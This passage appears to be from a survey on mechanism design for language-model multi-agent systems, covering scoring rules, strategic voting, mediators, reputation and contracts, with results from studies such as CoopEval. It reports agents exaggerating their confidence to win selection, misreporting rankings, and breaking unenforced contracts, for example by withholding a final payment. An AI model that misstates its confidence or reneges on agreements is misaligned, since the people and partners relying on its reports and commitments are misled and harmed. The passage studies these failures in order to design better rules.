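Pooling also fails if agents don't report what they believe. Some systems pass on only the answers reported with the most confidence, which gives an agent that wants its answer used a reason to exaggerate its confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this exaggeration by fixing each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asking it to report its confidence again under various payoffs. When selection was the only reward, reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the eligible agents moved past the cutoff for selection.

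The usual remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an agent its highest expected score when it reports its true belief. Zhou and colleagues used the score 1 − (r − y)², where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under this rule, overstating by d lowers the expected score by d². An agent whose true confidence is 0.70 loses only 0.0025 by claiming 0.75, so it probably gains by overstating if 0.75 gets it selected. With this score added to the reward for selection, confidence still rose by 0.070, and 51.6% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff.

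To remove the motive, the designer must also subtract the value of selection from the agent's payoff. In a further test, where a tool showed the agents what each possible report would earn, 75.3% crossed the cutoff with the plain score and 2.1% did with the subtraction. The subtraction requires knowing what selection is worth to an agent, which is easy if the platform pays selected agents in credits and much harder if the agent's principal profits in some other way.

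### Conflicts of preference

When agents want different things, there is no right answer for a majority to find, so the question is whether they will vote honestly. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by voting dishonestly, because a vote for the option it likes less can only help that option win.

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, rules this out when three or more options can win. Suppose that agents may rank the options in any order and that a deterministic rule picks one winner from their rankings. Then either one agent is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or an agent can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its ranking.

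Under the Borda count, for example, a ballot ranking three options gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and none to its third. Suppose the planner ranks the providers A, B, C, both coders rank them B, A, C, and ties go to A.

| The planner's ballot | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (sincere) | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 0 | B |
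| A, C, B | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | A, on the tie-break |

The planner gets its favourite by moving B to last place. This is risky if every agent does the same. Suppose two agents truly rank the providers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. If all four put their favourite's main rival last, each provider gets 4 points, and a random tie-break would choose C, which all four like least, one time in three.

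A group can get around the theorem by relaxing one of its conditions. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is strategy-proof, but it leaves the decision to chance. If the options lie on a line and each agent prefers options closer to its ideal, choosing the median of the agents' stated ideals is also strategy-proof. Suppose three agents want to spend 5, 8 and 15 million tokens on testing. The median is 8, and the agent that wants 15 can't raise it by asking for 100. Strategy-proof auctions avoid the problem by using payments, which votes don't have.

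Having agents vote on a whole ranking, such as the order in which to fix bugs, may not prevent strategic voting either. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that with five or more items and an even number of voters, no ranking rule can be strategy-proof if it treats all voters equally and respects every preference they all share. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out a similar problem with votes about facts. When a group judges three or more connected questions, some members may be able to steer the result by misstating their judgements.

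These theorems imply that opportunities to manipulate exist. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't establish how hard these opportunities are to exploit. To exploit one, an agent needs to know enough about the other ballots, work out which false ballot helps, and be willing to submit it.

### Whether language models vote strategically

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, built a benchmark of 600 elections to test the second and third of these conditions. Each election has five voters and three, four or five options. A language model sees its own preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break, and then casts a ballot. A program called an oracle tries every ballot the model could have cast, at most 120, to determine which was best and whether a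 false ballot would have helped. In half of the elections, a false ballot would have helped.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Success of a random ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 26.9% |
| Borda | Most points, with more points for higher places | 12.8% |
| Approval | Most approvals, with each voter approving any number of options | 18.7% |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places | 29.9% |
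| Copeland | Most wins in head-to-head comparisons | 21.7% |

The last column gives the share of manipulable elections in which a random ballot improves the result for the voter. The benchmark's main measure is the same share for the model's ballots. Four other measures track how often the model finds the best possible ballot, votes insincerely without gaining when it could have gained, votes insincerely when it could not have gained, and casts an invalid ballot. The benchmark uses four prompts, which respectively instruct the model to vote by its true preferences, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting matters, and to act as an expert on voting.

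The benchmark has no results for language models yet. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report only calibration baselines from an always-sincere voter, a random voter, and the oracle itself. For approval voting, they define the sincere ballot as approving the top half of the options, so a model that approves only its favourite counts as insincere even though it has not misstated its preferences.

The nearest evidence on voting comes from neural networks trained to manipulate elections. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, cited by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, trained more than 100,000 of these networks and gave them limited information about the other voters. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count fairly easily but had difficulty exploiting instant runoff.

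For language models, we have to look at rules that assign places based on rankings. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank five partners, such as schools or employers, while knowing everyone's preferences. They tested two strategy-proof rules, the provisional-acceptance procedure that Zhu and colleagues used for schools and a rule that lets agents choose in random order. Under both, close to 100% of rankings were truthful in most groups of trials. Under the Boston rule, schools accept students for good in each round, so an agent that ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find its second choice full. Misreporting can therefore help an agent, and the models often misreported.

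So these models weren't simply honest by habit, but they didn't follow the theory exactly either. Under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule in which agents in effect swap their priorities, Gemini's rankings were mostly truthful only 70% to 90% of the time. The models were also less truthful when the story was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries.

### Who decides what goes to a vote

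An honest vote can still give a poor result if the wrong proposal reaches the ballot. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a single proposal, and all three voted on it. If it failed, every group got a fallback payoff.

GPT-4.1 was tested in 12 games where interests conflicted, each played under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and all 15 left some group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. A veto therefore protected the minority but led to many missed agreements.

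Ali then studied unanimity more closely with Qwen3-Next-80B. In one game, the fallback paid the groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71, so the second representative vetoed it and everyone got the fallback. The proposer played badly, since another plan would have paid its group 57 and still left the others better off.

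Across 60 such games, proposals that benefited everyone passed only 6 times. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 passed. Picking plans at random would put about that many on the ballot, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. The representative that stood to lose had asked for a plan that benefited everyone in all 60 games, so a rule that put its request to the vote might do better, but Ali didn't test one.

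The voters made no mistakes. They approved all 37 proposals that helped everyone, and on each of the other 83, the representative whose group would have lost voted no. Honesty was a dominant strategy because a yes-or-no vote on one proposal has only two outcomes, so we can't infer from this result how these models would vote among three options. The proposer's power also matters when agents hold approval votes on contracts or mediators, because someone has to draft the candidates.

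### Joint texts without payments

When agents have to agree on a text, such as a shared policy or a summary of their positions, the number of possible proposals is practically unlimited. The token auction described earlier gives more influence to agents that pay more. Other methods give every agent equal weight and charge nothing. In one approach, used by Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a language model writes several candidate statements and the participants vote on them. Blair and Larson (2025) object in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that this lets the model that writes the candidates control the agenda, much as Ali's proposer does.

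They apply fairness to the choice of each token instead. Each agent i has its own language model, for example a shared model prompted with that agent's opinion. The agent's utility from a statement X is P_i(X), the probability that its model would write exactly that statement. The method finds the lottery over statements that maximizes the product of the agents' expected utilities,

Π_i Σ_X p(X) P_i(X),

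where p(X) is the probability of drawing X. It then writes the text token by token, choosing each token with the probability that the lottery gives to the statements that continue that way.

Suppose two agents' models can produce only statement X and a third agent's model can produce only Y. If x is the probability of X, the product is proportional to x²(1 − x), which is largest at x = 2/3. The lottery therefore chooses Y a third of the time, whereas a majority vote would always choose X. In general, the lottery lies in the *core*, which means that no group of agents could take its proportional share of the probability (two thirds for two agents out of three) and use it to make some members better off and none worse off.

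A company usually wants one text, though, and no lottery. For that case, Blair and Larson look for the statement that is best for whichever agent likes it least, by maximizing

min_i Σ_t log π_i(a_t),

where π_i(a_t) is the probability that agent i's model gives to token a_t after the text so far. They can't examine every statement, because the number grows exponentially with length, so they use *beam search*, which keeps a few promising partial texts at each step and extends them.

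They compared the methods on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data, scoring each method by the perplexity of its text for the least satisfied agent. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, so lower is better. Beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary drafts and 9.67 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine. The comparison favours beam search because it optimizes the quantity being scored. It is also uncertain how well the score reflects what people want. Blair and Larson found only a fairly low correlation between the model probabilities that perplexity is based on and 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion.

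Agents can still gain by submitting dishonest models. Suppose there are three possible statements. Agent 1's model gives X a probability of 0.6, a compromise 0.3 and Y 0.1, and agent 2's model gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The rule picks the compromise because the lower of the two agents' probabilities is 0.3 for the compromise and 0.1 for X and Y. If agent 1 instead submits probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the rule picks X, because the lower probability is still 0.1 for X but is now 0.05 for the other two. Agent 1 gains by exaggerating, as coder A did with its curve, and the rule has no payment to discourage it.

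The same problem affects the choice among finished statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) judges voting rules by the *proportional veto core*, a criterion that lets any group of voters block a share of the options in proportion to its size. Of the standard rules tested, the Borda count came closest to meeting this criterion, while instant runoff came second to last and plurality last. These comparisons took the voters' preferences as given. A company that writes all its agents' prompts and tells them to rank statements honestly can reasonably use Borda. On a marketplace, where each agent wants its own principal's text to win, Borda's advantage may disappear, since Holliday's networks learned to exploit it fairly easily.

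## Mediators, compared with contracts, reputation and repeated play

Monderer and Tennenholtz define a mediator as a party, such as a program on a company's server, that publishes what it will do for whichever agents let it choose for them. It binds only the agents that choose to use it, whereas a vote also binds the agents on the losing side. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, stresses that a mediator must be reliable but can't enforce anything, because every agent remains free to act for itself.

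Formally, a mediator consists of a set of messages that each agent may send and a joint strategy for every group of agents that might send one. The simplest kind accepts only the message "act for me". Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite Monderer and Tennenholtz's proof that this simple kind can support any equilibrium that a more elaborate mediator can.

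Suppose the coders' testing game, in which each coder gains by skipping the tests, also has a mediator. If both coders delegate to the mediator, it tests for both, and if only one delegates, it skips the tests for that coder.

| | B tests | B skips | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A skips** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, delegating earns A 3 points, the same as skipping and more than testing. If B skips, delegating earns 1, again the same as skipping. If B delegates too, A gets 2 from delegating, 1 from skipping and 0 from testing. Delegating is therefore a dominant strategy, but only *weakly* dominant, because it ties with skipping when B tests or skips. Both coders skipping is still an equilibrium, and a bad one, because neither gains by delegating if they expect the other to skip.

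This works only if delegation is binding. If the mediator only advised both coders to test, a coder who expected the other to follow the advice would skip testing and earn 3. The mediator that Cobben and colleagues added to their prompts only gave advice.

A mediator's advice is enough when the agents only need to coordinate. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give the example of two owners who each choose a message format for their negotiating agents. If the formats match, one owner gets 5 and the other gets 3, and the format determines who gets more. If the formats differ, both lose 2. A mediator can toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both. Each owner then gets 4 on average, and neither wants to ignore the recommendation if the other follows it, since the formats would then differ and both would lose 2.

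### Threats and their cost

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case for a mediator because skipping is always the best choice for a coder who delegates alone. In other games, a player who delegates alone has no choice that is always best. In one version of the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a business, and the business decides at the same time whether to share its returns. If the business shares, the investor gets 10 by investing and 6 by holding back. If the business keeps everything, the investor gets 0 by investing and 4 by holding back. A mediator that acts for the investor alone must commit to a plan without seeing what the business does, so whatever the plan, the investor could have done better alone in at least one case. No mediator can therefore make delegating a dominant strategy in this game, but it can make delegation by both players an equilibrium.

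Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that equilibrium is always possible in symmetric games, where all the agents have the same choices and face the same payoffs. Every such game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium in which all the agents play the same strategy, possibly a random one, and each expects some payoff w. The mediator can pick the outcome with the largest total payoff and assign the roles in it at random, so that each agent expects an equal share. If one agent stays out, the mediator plays the equilibrium strategy for all the others, so that agent gets at most w, which can't exceed an equal share of the largest total.

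This protects the arrangement against one agent leaving, but several might leave together. According to Tennenholtz, if the number of agents in a symmetric game is divisible by k! (the product of the numbers from 1 to k), there is a mediator that achieves the highest total payoff and withstands departures by groups of up to k agents. With six agents, this covers groups of up to three. With four, it covers only pairs, and larger groups might be able to break the arrangement.

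A mediator that only maximizes its own delegators' payoffs can give agents a reason not to delegate. Suppose three coders have 1 credit each and can put it into a pot that doubles and is then split equally among all three. If everyone delegates and the mediator contributes for everyone, each coder ends up with 2. If coder C stays out, contributing is still best for the other two, since it leaves each of them with 1.33 credits instead of 1. But coder C then has 2.33, so it prefers to stay out. To keep coder C in, the mediator has to commit to contributing nothing unless all three delegate.

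Ivanov and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a mediator alongside learning agents (small neural networks, not language models) for games where nobody knows the best plan in advance. When they trained the mediator only to maximize its delegators' total reward, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator's aim conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit those who did delegate. They solved this by adding training constraints that made delegation worthwhile for each agent. The mediator could also achieve more when each delegation lasted for several steps.

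The threat also hurts the agents that delegate. If coder C stays out because of a bug, the other two each lose a third of a credit with no benefit. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* criticizes such plans for this reason, giving the example of a mediator that punishes people by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, which harms everyone. The paper's own mediator maximizes the delegators' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the actions they chose themselves. If two coders both choose to skip the tests but let the mediator replace their actions, both end up testing and get 2 points each instead of 1. In the game with the pot, however, this gentler mediator would contribute for two coders while the third kept its credit. A designer must therefore choose between protecting the delegators and deterring the agents that stay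 out.

### When meeting again is enough

Agents that keep meeting can do without a mediator. Suppose that after each round the two coders work together again with probability δ. Each tests until the other skips, and from then on always skips. If both follow this strategy, each expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A coder that skips now gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Testing is at least as good if

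2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.8, testing is worth 10 points and skipping 7. With δ = 0.3, testing is worth 2.9 and skipping 3.4, so cooperation breaks down.

The coders must not know which round is the last. If they knew it was the tenth, both would skip in that round. Neither would then have anything to lose by skipping in the ninth, and so on back to the first. They also need a memory, because a language model that starts each job with an empty context can't retaliate for an earlier job unless the scaffold gives it a record of what happened.

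A reputation system uses the same threat when partners change. If a coder skips the tests today, its next partner may skip them too. But coder A needs to know more than what its new partner B did last time. If B skipped the tests with coder C, B may have been exploiting C or punishing C for skipping earlier, and A can tell which only by checking C's record.

Contracts change the payoffs instead. Suppose both coders sign an agreement under which anyone who tests collects 2 points from the other. If both test, the payments cancel and each still gets 2. A coder who skips while the other tests now gets 1 instead of 3, and a coder who tests while the other skips gets 2 instead of 0, so testing is better whatever the other does. The contract requires someone who can check whether a coder really tested, and it has to cover the cases that come up. A mediator needs no payments, but it must be able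 to do the testing itself or control the agent that does it.

### Six models under four kinds of rule

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared these approaches using the same models and games throughout. They tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with little reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small open-weight Qwen3-30B. The models played the coders' prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and two others:

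- In the *public goods game*, three players each decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the *traveler's dilemma*, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns $2 more than the lower price and the other earns $2 less than it, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

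Tewolde and colleagues first proved a theorem that covers all four approaches. If every player prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, mediators and contracts can each make that outcome an equilibrium, and so can repeated play and reputation if another round is likely enough. In each proof, the players aim for the preferred outcome and fall back on the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. The new equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that carrying out the threats is in the players' own interest if someone does deviate. For reputation, this stronger property requires the fuller records that include the partners' partners.

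The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If everyone defects throughout and refuses every contract, no single player gains by doing otherwise. In theory the four approaches are equally able to support cooperation, so the experiment tests whether models reach the cooperative equilibrium.

Each agent wrote a proposal for a mediator or a contract, and the agents chose one by approval vote, with ties broken at random. They then played the game, and each agent could decline to use the winning proposal. Under repetition and reputation, agents saw the last three rounds, and each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. One version of reputation showed only a partner's own recent rounds, and the fuller version also showed the earlier rounds of that partner's partners.

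The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0 means the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 means the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
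| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without any rule, only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in games other than the public goods game. The other models defected whether or not they reasoned first.

Contracts did best on average, but almost all of their lead over mediators comes from the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts and mediators scored within 0.05 of each other, and in the trust game repetition beat both. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice if the partner cooperates too. The two versions of reputation scored 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5 there, while contracts scored 4.33, the lowest of the five rules. The averages therefore depend as much on the choice of games as on the rules.

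### Why mediators and reputation fell short

Mediators did badly in the public goods game partly because all three agents have to delegate, and a single agent that stays out triggers the fallback for everyone. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models, and 44% of the possible pairs include neither of these two, compared with only 30% of the possible trios.

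GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant strategy and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This is a mistake, because an agent with a dominant strategy gains nothing by being unpredictable. Under mediators, GPT-4o scored 0.24 on average and Qwen3-30B 0.58, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87.

Some proposals were also badly designed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Contracts for the public goods game were better, with 94% making cooperation a dominant strategy. One good proposal was often enough, because the agents could vote for it. At least one proposal usually won every agent's approval, and the agents accepted winning contracts even more often.

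Contracts can also leave one agent much worse off than the others, which an average across agents doesn't show. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, though its score varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, but this weakness mostly disappeared once the population contained fewer defectors. A mediator that moves no points between agents limits such losses.

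Reputation failed for a different reason. The models almost always defected against partners that had just defected, as the theory requires, but they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, average payoffs rose from 1.32 to 1.54 points as the chance of another round fell from 0.9 to 0.7. In theory, a lower chance of another round should make cooperation harder, because players have less to lose in future rounds. So what cooperation there was did not come mainly from concern about how future partners would respond.

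Tewolde suggests that the models do better when a rule makes the right choice easy to see. A contract states the new payoffs and a mediator reduces the problem to one decision, but agents have to interpret a record of past rounds. This would explain why they cooperated less with the fuller record, even though it contains more useful information. The comparison was also uneven, because agents under mediators and contracts could first agree on a plan by voting, while agents under reputation had no chance to agree on what counts as good behaviour. Reputation might work much better with a stated norm.

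### What happens when better earners spread

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who switch to models that earn more. All six configurations start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows in proportion to

e^(0.1u),

where u is its average payoff against the current population, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1.

| Rule | Equal shares | After selection |
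|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, selection removes the one model that sometimes cooperates. With any of the three rules, it removes models that play badly, and those that remain cooperate almost perfectly. Reputation isn't in the table because the simulation needs payoffs for fixed match-ups, but partners change under reputation. A model's success can depend on which other models are present. In one public goods simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished second from last.

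This is encouraging for an owner who worries that competition will gradually reduce cooperation. But the simulation selected only among six existing models, none built to exploit the others. It doesn't show what would happen if someone trained an agent to find weaknesses in a mediator's plan or to propose unfair contracts that looked fair.

### How far the comparison carries

CoopEval mainly tests one of the five premises behind such rules, that agents find the strategy that best serves their goal. The experiment was set up to meet the other four. The prompts told every agent to maximize its points and stated all payoffs in points, so the agents had a clear goal that the payoffs affected. The software carried out every delegation and payment, and the agents couldn't talk to each other outside the rules. In other settings, agents may care much less about points, such as a coding agent whose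 goal is to get its module through the tests.

Within these limits, the results are better evidence about incentives than Cobben and colleagues' experiment with advice. The prompts didn't urge the models to cooperate, and the models defected when there was no rule. If they had only been following instructions to be helpful, they would probably have cooperated then too. Their written reasons also mostly concerned their own payoff and how the others would respond.

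The games in CoopEval are very small. A mediator's plan consisted of one action for each possible number of delegators, so a two-player game with two actions has only four possible mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects otherwise. This mediator may well have appeared in the models' training data, although the prompts omitted the game's name and gave its actions neutral labels. A mediator for the payment-page team would have to decide how to test many kinds of code, without some of the information the agents have about their modules. Every payoff in CoopEval was public, so the experiment didn't test how mediators perform when agents have private information.

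Each match-up ran only three times, which is too few to compare two models in a single game, so Tewolde and colleagues base their conclusions on the totals. Even in the totals, the averages for mediators and contracts have error margins of 0.08 and 0.04, so the gap of 0.11 between them could be due to chance. The gap between either of them and no rule is far too large to be due to chance.

The two models that did worst with mediators were also the oldest and the smallest. Current frontier models are stronger than any in the study and would probably delegate more reliably. Greater capability would not remove the remaining bad equilibria, because an agent that expects everyone else to defect is right to see no gain in delegating. An owner can make a better result more likely by choosing a mediator under which delegating is dominant, where the game allows it, and by explaining to every agent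 that it loses nothing by delegating.

Another possibility is to tell agents how similar they are, since an agent that expects its partner to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate. Tewolde reports that models generally cooperated more when they received a higher similarity score. But arbitrary scores had about the same effect as scores from meaningful tests, and the models tended to overestimate their similarity to others. Anyone who can supply a false score could therefore use it to exploit the models.

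### Choosing which agents to deploy

The mediators described so far act on the choices of a fixed set of agents. But companies also choose which agents to send, and what suits one company depends on what the others deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a separate game, played before the agents meet, and argue that it needs mediators too.

In their main example, two companies will bargain over a contract through agents. Each can deploy a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Stronger models create a larger surplus to divide. The tool also increases the surplus, but it costs money and shifts bargaining power to company 2. The table gives the payoffs, with company 1's first, and their total:

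| Company 2 deploys | Company 1 deploys strong | Total | Company 1 deploys cheap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 8.14 | 4.84, 2.24 | 7.08 |
| **Cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 8.22 | 4.62, 3.85 | 8.47 |
| **Strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 7.46 | 4.05, 2.36 | 6.41 |
| **Cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 7.55 | 3.90, 3.90 | 7.80 |

The cheap model is dominant for company 1, and the cheap model with the tool is dominant for company 2. They end up with 3.90 each, a total of 7.80. Both would be better off with strong models and no tool, which gives a total of 8.14.

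A platform that hosts the bargaining could ban the tool. Both companies would then choose cheap models, and the total would rise to 8.47, the highest in the table. But company 2 would get 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it would have a small reason to oppose the ban or move to another platform.

The voluntary rules discussed earlier avoid this problem. Suppose a mediator deploys strong models without the tool if both companies delegate, and makes the dominant choice for a company that delegates alone. Both companies then gain by delegating, though company 1 gains only 0.01. A contract does better, because if company 1 pays company 2 between 0.05 and 0.72 to leave out the tool, both gain and the total reaches 8.47. The contract would require the platform to be able to check that company 2's agent has no access to market prices.

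Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to data from a bargaining game in which two language models take turns making offers. The data gave average payoffs for every pairing of 13 models, across many versions of the game. If each side picks its model to maximize its own payoff, the only equilibrium is Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They calculated that limiting both sides to a set of Gemini models would raise the total payoff by about 11%, and that recommending pairs of models, and giving companies vouchers whenever both follow the recommendation, would raise it by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about a third of that 30% gain.

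These figures are calculated equilibria among models that are now old, and no company changed its choice. The 11% gain requires the platform to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash as well. If that model stays available, there is a second equilibrium in which both sides choose it, and the total is then lower than with no restriction. A platform that restricts the choice of models therefore needs good estimates of how every remaining pair will perform, and has to update them whenever a new model comes out.

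Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a platform's restriction can harm outsiders, such as the makers of excluded models and tools, and suggest counting those outsiders as players in the game. That is harder if the platform also sells one of the permitted models, because it then profits from the restriction even if the bargaining doesn't improve.

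## Contracts and what they leave uncovered

A *contract* between agents is an enforced transfer that depends on observed actions, such as a payment from company 1 to company 2 if company 2 leaves out its price tool. The agents agree beforehand who will pay whom for each combination of actions. Each agent then acts as it likes, and a program or another third party makes the agreed payment.

In the coders' testing game, a coder that skips testing while the other tests gets 3 points, and the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract that requires a coder that skips alone to give the other 1.5 points.

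| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A skips** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 2 points from testing and 1.5 from skipping. If B skips, A gets 1.5 from testing and 1 from skipping. Testing is now a dominant strategy, and it would be under any payment above 1 point, because a coder saves 1 point by skipping. Both coders want to sign, since without the contract they would both skip and get 1 point.

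The payment has to be larger if the checks are unreliable. If the checker catches a skipped test with probability q and the payment is t, testing is dominant when qt is above 1. A payment of 1.5 is enough only if the checker catches more than two thirds of skipped tests. If it catches half of them, the payment must be above 2.

### Early results with learning agents

The contract with the 1.5-point payment comes from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022). Its prisoner's dilemma uses the coders' payoffs with 3 subtracted from each. The agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. In another of the paper's games, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others and the apples stop growing. Under a contract, one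 agent pays another for each polluted square it cleans, and the extra apples are worth more than the payments.

Two older ideas, reward gifts and binding promises, don't solve this game. Agents that can give each other part of their reward have no reason to, because giving only reduces their own reward. Binding promises to take a particular action fail because the agent that promises to clean ends up worse off.

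Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, contracts can always solve the problem. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. The proposer can pick the plan with the largest total payoff, attach a heavy penalty for departing from it, and charge the others a fee for signing. Since the fee can take everything the others gain, the proposer keeps the whole improvement and wants it to be as large as possible. Every subgame perfect equilibrium is therefore efficient, but it can be very unfair. In the testing game, coder A could demand a fee of just under 1 point, leaving itself with almost 3 points and coder B with barely more than it gets without a contract.

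The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state of the game and that the contract can identify any agent that departs from the plan. Some penalties may have to be as large as the total reward an agent could ever earn. The agents can't break a contract, because the software adds the payments directly to the reward they learn from.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

A language model's contract is often just text that both sides have accepted. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do with such agreements. A customer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiated catering deliveries over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries alternating. Ingredient prices changed at random, food spoiled, and only the supplier could see its own stock and costs. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

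Almost all the negotiations ended in agreement, but none of the contracts had a clause covering deliveries that fell short. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. Simple bargaining programs that conceded step by step did better.

Sajja and colleagues tested whether models comply with contracts by giving them ready-made ones and a partner program that complied for as long as they did. The model broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the food had arrived. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games. In one of them, it stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its costs. The models broke contracts first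 about as often when the contracts were easy to keep.

The prompts had told the models to maximize their own utility, and withholding the last payment does that if nobody enforces the contract and the parties never meet again. Forbidding the models to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the partner again, reduced the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With these changes, the models also earned less, particularly as suppliers.

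Software can enforce some of these terms. In the interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, published by the UK research funder ARIA, the researcher Samuele Marro says that agents can now negotiate agreements in seconds and write them as blockchain programs that neither side can tamper with. Such a program could hold the customer's last payment and release it on delivery. But it would still need a reliable report that the food had arrived and was fit to eat.

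### Effort that a contract can't see

Contracts had the highest average score in CoopEval, where the software observed every action. In real work, a log may show that coder A ran its tests but not whether it thought hard about what could go wrong. An agent that has to take an observable action can still save effort on work that nobody can observe, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, with Marro among them, built games with this feature. They split each action of a prisoner's dilemma into a version with high effort and one with low effort, and let contracts depend only on the action. Suppose a contract already forces both coders to test. With payoffs that fit Huang and colleagues' construction, the coders are then left with this game:

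| | B makes a high effort | B makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes a high effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A makes a low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

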